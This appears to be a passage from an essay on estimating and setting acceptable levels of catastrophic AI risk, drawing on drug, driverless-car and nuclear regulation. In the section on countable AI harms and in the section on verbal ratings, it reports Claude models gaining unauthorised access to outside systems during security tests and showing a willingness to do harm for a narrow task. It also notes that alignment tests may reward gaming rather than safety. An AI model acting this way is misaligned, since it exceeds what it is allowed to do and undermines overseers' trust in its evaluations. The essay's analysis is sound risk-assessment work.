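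Safeguards have the same problem. If one developer improves its safeguards so that they fail only 10% of the time, the total falls from 9.9% to 9.8%, so its managers might reasonably doubt that the improvement was worthwhile. If all five do it, the total falls to 4.1%. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry for a similar reason. A company that can't change what the others do can fairly defend itself with this arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't give a regulator with authority over all five a reason to accept the total.

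Marginal risk is still useful. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, holding back a new one protects people very little, and assessors should report this. They should give the total risk beside the marginal risk, so that readers can see which one the decision relies on.

An assessor should use the same comparator for benefits as for risks. If an attacker could turn to a competitor's model, so could a student or a cancer researcher, and the new model's marginal benefit shrinks along with its marginal risk. A company that counts all of a model's benefits but only the risk it adds uses two comparators and will nearly always get a favourable balance.

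### Driverless cars have a comparator

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, can compare its cars with human drivers, a kind of comparison that developers of general-purpose models can't make. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

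Waymo's cars have one task, driving, and the company can count both their miles and their crashes. Human drivers doing the same task on the same kind of road are the obvious comparison. This comparison also covers people who never chose the product, since a pedestrian can be hit by a human driver or by a Waymo. The risk that AI models pose to fraud victims is harder to assess, because nobody counts the conversations that could have led to fraud or knows how many of the frauds would have happened anyway.

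The result depends on what "comparable" means. Waymo did the analysis itself and had to adjust for where and when its cars drive. The human average includes drunk and half-asleep drivers, so a car can beat it without matching a careful, sober driver. The right comparator depends on who would otherwise have been driving, and some passengers would have taken a bus. Waymo also updates its software, so the 270 million miles probably combine several versions.

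Counts of injury crashes also miss some behaviour that worries regulators. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so these events would not add to its count of injury crashes. The cars kept running on city streets, so California had in effect narrowed the product's indication. It could do this because the product had a stated use.

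Even 270 million miles is too few to say much about deaths. Americans have roughly 1.2 or 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had three or four over that distance. Counts that small can look good or bad by chance, like the haemorrhages in the lecanemab trial, so Waymo would need several times the mileage to compare deaths reliably.

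## How can an unmeasured chance of catastrophe enter the assessment?

Drug companies have the same difficulty with rare side effects as Waymo has with deaths, because a harm that affects one patient in several thousand will usually not appear in a trial of several hundred. Regulators often approve such drugs anyway, and they use a short calculation to work out how common a harm could be and still not have appeared in the trial.

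### The rule of three

Suppose *n* patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If each patient's true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The question is how large *p* could be before a clean result becomes surprising, and statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small risks ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

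p ≈ 3/n

If a trial finds no cases of a harm among 300 patients, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100, and if it finds none among 3,000, the risk could still be about 1 in 1,000. Roughly three out of four trials with 3,000 patients would find no cases of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

Few drug trials include 3,000 patients. Under guidelines that American, European and Japanese regulators agreed in 1994, a company should usually have tested a long-term drug for a non-life-threatening condition on about 1,500 people, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of the 1,500 suffers a given harm, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. If a harm takes a year to develop and none of the 100 people tested for that long suffers it, its rate could still be as high as 3%.

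Regulators also look for milder events that tend to precede a serious one. When a drug injures the liver badly enough to cause jaundice, about one patient in ten dies or needs a transplant. If 2 of the 2,000 people in a trial have this injury, the FDA can expect fatal or near-fatal liver failure in about 1 patient in 10,000, even if nobody in the trial died.

### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is an antibody that keeps immune cells out of the brain, where they cause the damage in multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it in November 2004, after one year of results from two ongoing trials in which about 1,200 people were taking the drug. Patients who took it alone had about two-thirds fewer relapses than those on placebo, a much larger reduction than existing drugs had achieved.

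On 28 February 2005 the manufacturers of natalizumab suspended sales after two patients who had taken it with another drug, interferon, developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that often kills and usually disables those who survive. Doctors then reviewed the case of a patient who had taken natalizumab for Crohn's disease and died in 2003, apparently of a brain tumour, and found that this patient had also had PML.

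So a case had occurred before approval, but nobody had recognised it. The rule of three assumes somebody notices the harm when it happens, which is a strong assumption for a disease few doctors ever see.

Researchers then examined 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials, for an average of about 18 months, and found no further confirmed cases. From the three known cases, they estimated a risk of about 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. In June 2006 the FDA let the drug back on the market for use on its own, mainly by patients whom other treatments had failed. Every patient, prescriber and infusion centre had to join a register, and doctors had to check patients for signs of infection after three months, after six months, and every six months after that.

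The estimate held up fairly well. By early 2012 doctors had confirmed 212 cases among about 99,600 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. With that many cases, researchers could see that the risk varied more than a hundredfold between groups of patients. It was about 11 per 1,000 for patients who had antibodies to the virus, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. For patients without the antibodies it was less than 0.1 per 1,000. Doctors could now use a blood test to tell many patients which group they were in.

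Two of the first three patients died. But the FDA could correct its mistake because people fell ill one at a time, so a few cases were enough to reveal the risk to thousands of other patients. Investigators knew how many people had taken the drug, so they could calculate a rate from three cases. And once a patient stopped the infusions, the added risk faded within months.

### Which AI harms are like this

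Developers can count some AI harms in much the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched some 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

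That search resembles the re-examination of natalizumab patients and began with the same weakness, since the original scan missed a case. Turning the count into a rate is harder, because an assessor could defend either of two denominators. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, so the rates differ by a factor of about 2,500. The smaller set contains the situations in which Claude might have had internet access, and the larger one is mostly ordinary training and testing.

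We also can't use these incidents to predict a catastrophe the way doctors use jaundice to predict liver failure. The one-in-ten figure for jaundice comes from many patients whose livers did fail. There have been no AI catastrophes, so we can't work out how many break-ins precede one, or whether one would come with that kind of warning at all.

A record without catastrophes puts only a loose limit on the risk. Anthropic found no catastrophe in its 481 million transcripts, so by the rule of three the chance per transcript is probably below 1 in 160 million. At that limit, the next 481 million transcripts would still contain three catastrophes on average. Counting by year also gives a loose limit. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and even four full years without a catastrophe would exclude only risks above about 53% a year. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years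 without a catastrophe. The models would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace them every few months with more capable ones.

The natalizumab remedy fails too, because one event could harm millions of people before anybody had a second case to study. Withdrawing the model afterwards might also achieve nothing. For example, if someone had used it to help make a contagious virus, switching it off would not stop the epidemic.

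Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk that humans lose control of AI, even a few months ahead.

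### The break-even probability

An assessor who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a model, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *p* the probability that the release adds. On average the release does more good than harm if B is greater than p × L. The two sides are equal at

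p* = B/L

American regulators use this method when they lack an estimate of a quantity. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, has worked out how many terrorist attacks a rule would have to prevent to be worth its cost, without estimating how many it would prevent.

For a purely illustrative example, take a benefit of $100 billion. That is generous for a single release, given that Furman puts the effect of the whole American AI boom on GDP at some $200 billion a year. US agencies value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million, and a round $10 million lets us express losses as deaths:

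| Illustrative loss (L) | Equivalent in deaths | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1 million | 1% |
| $1,000 trillion | 100 million | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| $82,000 trillion | Everyone alive | About 1 in 820,000 |

Even if everyone agreed that the release adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the company should go ahead if the catastrophe would kill a million people but not if it would kill 100 million. Better evidence about *p* would not settle whether to release, because the answer depends on the guess for *L*. The value per death is also unreliable at this scale. Economists derive it from what people accept for tiny changes in their own risk, such as extra pay for a dangerous job, and it leaves out future generations who would never be born.

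Companies more often have to decide whether to delay a model than whether to release it at all. If a three-month delay forgoes a quarter of a year's benefit, or $25 billion in this example, it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a $10 trillion loss by at least 0.25 percentage points, or of a $1,000 trillion loss by at least 0.0025 points. Whether to delay may be easier to decide, because a safety team can say what it would do with three months even if it can't say how dangerous the model is.

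The calculation treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 million deaths as equivalent to 10,000 certain deaths. Many people would reject that equivalence. The formula gives the threshold only for someone who judges by average outcomes, and it doesn't settle how much risk a society should tolerate.

### Weitzman's argument

Using a single figure for *L* also hides the fact that a catastrophe could come in many sizes. The expected loss is the sum over all of them, so it depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the losses grow. In this invented example, both columns start from the same 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion loss:

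| Loss | Expected loss if each step is 100 times less likely | Expected loss if each step is 10 times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| $10,000 trillion | $0.01 billion | $10 billion |
| Total so far | About $11 billion | $40 billion |

In the middle column an assessor could ignore everything beyond the first row or two. In the last column every extra row adds another $10 billion, so the total depends on where the assessor stops. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme.

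In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that an unfamiliar danger tends to have a fat tail simply because we know little about it. If scientists knew exactly how much warming varies around its average, and it followed a bell curve, a result at least five standard deviations above the average would have a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, and the true spread may be larger than their estimate. With only four observations, the chance of a result at least five *estimated* standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 100.

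The other half of his argument is about how bad the extremes are. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to someone the poorer they are. In one of their standard formulas, its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the tail is also fat, the expected value of guarding against disaster is infinite, and society should pay almost anything for protection. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He didn't take the infinity literally, and he showed that it disappears once we limit how bad the worst outcome can be. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, and the data provide almost no evidence about where to set it.

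The climate economist William Nordhaus gave the main reply. The infinite result requires both a sufficiently fat tail and an unlimited value on avoiding ruin, and he thought people's behaviour contradicts the second assumption. Asteroids could end civilisation, but governments spend modest sums looking for them, and few people think this absurd. If the theorem applied literally, it would require unlimited spending on asteroids, engineered viruses and every other conceivable disaster at once, which leaves no way to choose between them.

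Delay can carry a catastrophic risk too. If a held-back model would have helped scientists stop a pandemic, or if a less careful company takes the lead, releasing and delaying both have fat tails, and comparing two infinite expected losses doesn't help us choose between them. Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier is partly an argument of this kind.

Nordhaus's reply seems right about the infinity, but Weitzman's weaker point still holds. An assessor who sets *L* at $10 trillion because anything larger seems far-fetched has probably made the most important choice in the calculation, and the reader needs to see that choice.

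### Ratings in words

AI companies mostly describe catastrophic risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned models very low but "not fully negligible", and Anthropic's February 2026 report used almost the same words. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still rated the risk "very low" for the more powerful Mythos Preview, but said it was higher than before. In August the rating became "low".

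Anthropic said it made the August change because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers the three incidents Anthropic had reported by then and a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The company saw a failure of operational security in these incidents, as well as motivated reasoning by the models and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

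According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating to "low" to reflect uncertainty. A Claude instance that reviewed the draft and had access to internal discussions reported that senior staff had argued both for and against the change. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether Anthropic thinks its models became more dangerous or has less faith in its own reasoning.

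Losing faith in the reasoning can be a sound reason to raise a rating. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out in 2010 that when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the result. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, and there is a 2% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

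0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,800, some 20 times what the argument claimed. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

Anthropic has already had one such flaw. In February it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", without considering the contractor platforms where its filters were off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the February risk as "low". Anthropic used Claude to search the contractors' conversations, and staff read the 62 flagged ones that had no obvious explanation, such as deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic wrote that discovering the flaw made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. This is probably the company's most informative statement about its uncertainty, and a one-word rating can't convey it.

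Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. Mowshowitz noticed that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is rated "low" in one part of the August argument. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating could not have been "very low". This would be difficult to overlook if the ratings were numbers.

Multiplying verbal probabilities is worse, because the same words can support opposite decisions. In August Anthropic argued that unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%, leaving a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.4% if "very unlikely" means 1%, and 0.004% if it means 0.01%. Under the illustrative figures above, the lower risk would justify release whether *L* is $10 trillion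 or $1,000 trillion, but the higher risk would justify it only at $10 trillion.

Drug regulators faced a similar problem with side effects and gave each frequency term a fixed numerical range. In a European drug leaflet, "very rare" means fewer than 1 patient in 10,000, "rare" means up to 1 in 1,000, and "uncommon" means up to 1 in 100. On the UN climate panel's scale, "very unlikely" means any probability up to 10%. Anthropic attached no numbers to the four ratings in its February summary. In a footnote, it gave a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a very large increase, but that is an increase of 0.05 percentage points if the starting risk is 0.1%, and 5 points if it is 10%.

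Staff can agree on a word when they would never agree on a number, and a change from "very low" to "low" shows the public which way the risk is moving. Using a word also avoids false precision, but it leaves a great deal of discretion to whoever chooses it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR could reach that judgment only because it examined the evidence behind the rating, and even then outsiders see only what the company shows them. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August rating, they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

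### Numerical estimates

Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the chance of a disaster. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that operators in the United States must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation, and that the risk of a large release of radiation is below 1 in a million. Engineers can try to estimate these risks because they know the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. They trace the combinations of failures that would lead to a meltdown and multiply the probabilities.

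Even these numbers should be read with caution. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years. Only one of the five reactors was American, and the designs differed greatly, so the figure doesn't refute the American estimates. But Fukushima shows that a calculation can leave out something like a tsunami that floods several reactors' backup generators at once.

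The French nonprofit SaferAI applied a similar method to AI-assisted cyberattacks in late 2025. It built nine models that each break an attack into steps. Experts estimated how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts. It then combined the estimates by running each of the nine models many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges.

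Because every assumption has its own number, a critic can reject one and recalculate. But the errors multiply, so if six numbers could each be off by a factor of two, their product could be off by a factor of 64. The method also suits cyberattacks better than loss of control, since insurers and police have records of past attacks to start from.

When there are no records, researchers can ask people for their estimates. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be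 screened.

The experts' answers imply that the probability rises by 1.2 percentage points a year. If each death is valued at $10 million, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $1 trillion, so the expected loss is at least $12 billion a year. That is small compared with a benefit of $100 billion. But if one in ten of these epidemics killed 100 million people, the expected loss would rise to over $1,200 billion a year and exceed the benefit. The decision therefore depends on the size of the loss even when experts have estimated the probability.

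It also isn't clear how far to trust the probabilities. Most of the experts expected AI to need until 2030 or later to match the virologists, but when researchers ran the test, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, appeared to have done so about five years early. Nobody can check the experts' estimates of the epidemics this way, because an event with a 1.5% chance most likely won't happen next year even if the estimate is ten times too low.

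The wording of a question can also affect the answer. A 2023 survey of several thousand AI researchers asked some of them for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability of the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI. The median was 10%, even though this is only one of the ways the outcome could happen and so can't be more probable. A single number in an effects table wouldn't show this kind of instability.

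### Ranges

An assessor can instead give a low and a high estimate, explain where each comes from, and work out the decision for every combination. Suppose the low estimate for the probability is 0.001% and the high one is 0.1%, with the same two losses as before. The expected losses are:

| | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.001% | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
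| Probability 0.1% | $10 billion | $1,000 billion |

Against a benefit of $100 billion, three of the four cells favour release. The assessor can then write that release is justified unless the probability is near the top of the range *and* the catastrophe could kill about 100 million people. Critics know what they would have to show, and the company knows that the most useful safeguards are those that limit how far a disaster could spread. Similarly, the EMA asks assessors to say how much extra toxicity a survival gain would justify.

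Counting the cells would be a mistake, because they are not equally likely and one of the losses is far larger than the others. If an assessor thought each cell equally plausible, the average expected loss would be about $255 billion, which is more than the benefit. The same problem arises when two experts disagree. If one says 1% and the other says 0.001%, someone who trusts both equally should use the ordinary average, 0.5%, rather than a middle value such as 0.03%, which is about 30 times more than one estimate and 30 times less than the other. The cautious expert's number almost completely determines that average, so an assessor needs to examine the reasons behind it more closely than anything else in the cell.

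A range can also be too wide to help. If it runs from one in a million to one in ten, it is compatible with any decision, and a company could use that as an excuse for doing what it already wanted. The company should at least report the range, say that the evidence does not decide the matter, and name the person who made the decision.

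## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

The break-even calculation gives every death the same value, whoever dies and whatever they stood to gain, but drug regulators take these differences into account. In the lenvatinib trial, 2.3% of patients died from side effects of the drug, and the EMA still backed it because the cancer typically progressed within four months on placebo. By contrast, RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998, and within about a year doctors had linked it to a dangerous blockage of the bowel in roughly 1 infant in 10,000. The government's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation, and the manufacturer stopped selling it.

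The vaccine caused serious harm about 200 times less often than lenvatinib caused death, but it was given to healthy infants in a country where the virus killed fewer than 100 children a year.

The FDA treats uncertainty in the same way. For a serious disease with few or no treatments, it may accept smaller trials or grant the faster type of approval that Makena got. It is unlikely to accept as much uncertainty for a mild disease that other drugs already treat. Patients helped bring about this faster approval. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested outside the FDA's headquarters because they were dying while trials continued. They were asking to take risks that they would bear themselves, and the agency introduced accelerated approval in 1992.

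### Asking patients what they would accept

Researchers can measure risk tolerance with a choice experiment, in which people choose between pairs of imaginary treatments. A team led by the health economist F. Reed Johnson published one in 2009 with 651 people who had multiple sclerosis, the disease that natalizumab treats. The treatments differed in how many relapses patients would have, how soon their disability would get worse, and how likely the drug was to cause PML (the brain infection linked to natalizumab), fatal liver failure or fatal leukaemia.

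A statistical model then works out from the choices how much weight people give each feature. The maximum acceptable risk is the point at which the risk cancels out the benefit:

maximum acceptable risk = weight of the benefit ÷ weight of one unit of risk

If a benefit has a weight of 1.2 and each extra 0.1 percentage points of risk has a weight of 0.3, people will on average accept an extra risk of up to 0.4 percentage points. In Johnson's study, the benefit was a fall in relapses from four to one and an increase from three years to five in the time before disability worsened. In return, patients would accept a yearly risk of 0.38% of death or disability from PML, 0.39% of death from liver failure, or 0.48% of death from leukaemia.

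Natalizumab's average PML risk over a patient's whole treatment is 2.1 per 1,000, which is less than these patients would have accepted in a single year. In the highest-risk group it is 11 per 1,000, nearly three times the risk they would have accepted in a year. The comparison is rough because the benefits in the survey were not exactly natalizumab's, but it suggests that the drug was acceptable for most patients and doubtful for the highest-risk group.

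The FDA's device centre sponsored a similar experiment on weight-loss devices with 540 obese adults. Even a relatively risk-tolerant person would accept a 0.01% risk of death only if they lost about 10% of their body weight and kept it off for five years. That risk is nearly 40 times smaller than the annual risk the multiple sclerosis patients would accept, as expected if tolerance depends on how bad the disease is.

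These experiments have weaknesses. The choices are hypothetical, many people find it hard to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, and an average can hide a large minority who would refuse any risk. The FDA treats the answers as evidence and makes the decision itself. Its approval sets a limit for the whole group of patients, but each patient can still say no.

### Exposure without consent

Most people exposed to an AI release don't urgently need it, so they are closer to the infants than to the cancer patients. Unlike patients, who can turn down a prescription, people who never use AI can't opt out of its risks.

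Other dangerous industries also expose people to risks they never agreed to. One response is to set stricter limits where people are especially vulnerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American oil and gas facilities, which must meet tighter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Requiring everyone's consent to an AI release would give any one person a veto, so some institution has to decide on other people's behalf. That is a reason to set a lower risk limit than individuals might choose for themselves.

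The comparison with healthy infants has a weakness, though. Everybody ages and dies, and if advanced AI could prevent much of that, the people exposed to its risks are also patients waiting for a treatment, and some would die because of a delay. Two academics have tried to work out how much risk this would justify.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, consumption per person grows by 10% for each year the AI runs, and each year brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

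δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American today, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The yearly loss is then 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and the society should stop when v reaches 10.

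How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v rises so slowly that the society should run the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the best choice is to stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% risk. When γ is 3, the tolerated risk is 2%.

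Jones also works out the largest one-off risk worth taking for a permanent change:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth instead of 2% | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies very little extra risk, because there is a limit to how much people can enjoy it. But if AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the model would justify a risk of more than one in four, since both the gain and the loss are measured in years of life.

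Jones doesn't offer these numbers as a policy, and he says he made up the 1% yearly risk. The result depends heavily on that figure. At 2% a year, the loss is 12% of a year's consumption against a gain of 10%, and the society should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three curvatures is right. The result also depends on how much the future counts. With infinite consumption, γ at 3 and less discounting of the future, the tolerated risk falls to 0.9% if AI doesn't lengthen life and rises to 91% if it does.

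In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) points out that Jones's model has a single planner choose for everyone. Real people would disagree. Jones expects poorer people to accept more risk. Under his formula, with γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want to run it at all. Whoever sets one level of risk for everyone is therefore choosing between these people, which a calculation based on average consumption does not show.

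The planner in Jones's model also can't spend money on safety or wait for the risk to fall. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to the model. Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025 and then found that a pause was the best choice in some cases. Jones considered safety spending in a later paper. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per capita.

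Jones's model, like the break-even calculation, counts only the average number of deaths. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than its death toll alone, and for those people, all of his limits are too high.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to risky heart surgery. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so waiting is not safe either.

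His simplest model compares two life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

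That version allows only two options, launching now or never. In a fuller one, safety work reduces the risk each year while people go on dying. Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the risk at which waiting any longer costs more life than it saves:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

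| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Launch when the risk is down to | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, the acceptable risk depends mostly on how fast researchers can make the system safer. If they make almost no progress, launching is the best choice even at terrible odds, because waiting barely reduces the risk. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes.

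The surgery analogy fails on consent, because a heart patient chooses the operation for themselves, whereas a few people would make the AI deployment decision for eight billion. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent and objects that Bostrom neglects what people want and whether they have agreed.

An average also doesn't show who gains most. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. If everyone gained 20 years, the limit would be about 69% for an 80-year-old with nine years left and about 22% for a child with 70 years left. Bostrom notes that *x* can also be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that plan,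 which is a good reason to treat 97% as the point where average life expectancy stops rising rather than as an acceptable risk.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. Including future generations would make extinction count as much worse and favour longer waits. He also accepts that if ordinary medicine or narrower AI led to a way to slow ageing, waiting much longer for superintelligence could make sense.

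The biggest problem with applying Bostrom's calculation to a company's next model is that it covers a different product. About 15 million people die every three months, but a company that delays a release by three months can count only the deaths that model would have prevented, and nobody has measured that number. Bostrom is still right that an assessment should include the harm of waiting, and drug reviewers already have a place for it in the row on current treatment options.

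The two models' answers also depend on whose interests count. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if a handful of executives decide.

### Limits set in advance

Most dangerous industries set risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be, before anyone proposes a particular project. Under American aviation rules, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators use two limits for a member of the public's yearly risk of death. They consider a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the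 risk until doing more would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Koessler and colleagues propose thresholds like these for frontier AI, mainly to help set the capability thresholds that companies already use. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the yearly risk is about 2%. If a regulator lets a model add at most half a percentage point to that risk, the model may raise each group's chance to at most 0.125%. The company would then work out which abilities could raise the chance that much, and test for them.

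The limit in this example allows a 25% increase, but the laboratory trial with 153 beginners would probably have missed even a doubling. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release alone, and want thresholds only to inform decisions until the estimates improve. They see an advantage in fixing the limit early, because a company that has already seen its estimate will be tempted to call it acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

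Regulators have chosen risk limits in three main ways: by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, by copying other industries, and, less often, by weighing costs and benefits. Copying hasn't produced much agreement. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than the number of deaths alone would justify. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths, and it falls with the square of the number of deaths, to 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Nobody designed that rule for global catastrophes, but extended to 100 million deaths it would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 10 billion billion, which no developer could demonstrate. The break-even calculation, which assumed a $100 billion benefit, allowed 1 in 10,000.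 An assessor who borrows a limit from another industry has to say which kind of rule it comes from.

Some later proposals let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI write their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the EU's AI Office. Also in 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues urged developers to calculate the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI. They named the figure after Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb. According to a 1959 magazine interview, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, a limit he apparently chose himself.

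Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the acceptable level of risk, because the harm falls mainly on outsiders and companies have poor incentives to account for it. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies set this level in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and that developers then have to show they meet it. They note that such rules often arrive only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed.

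### What the public says it would accept

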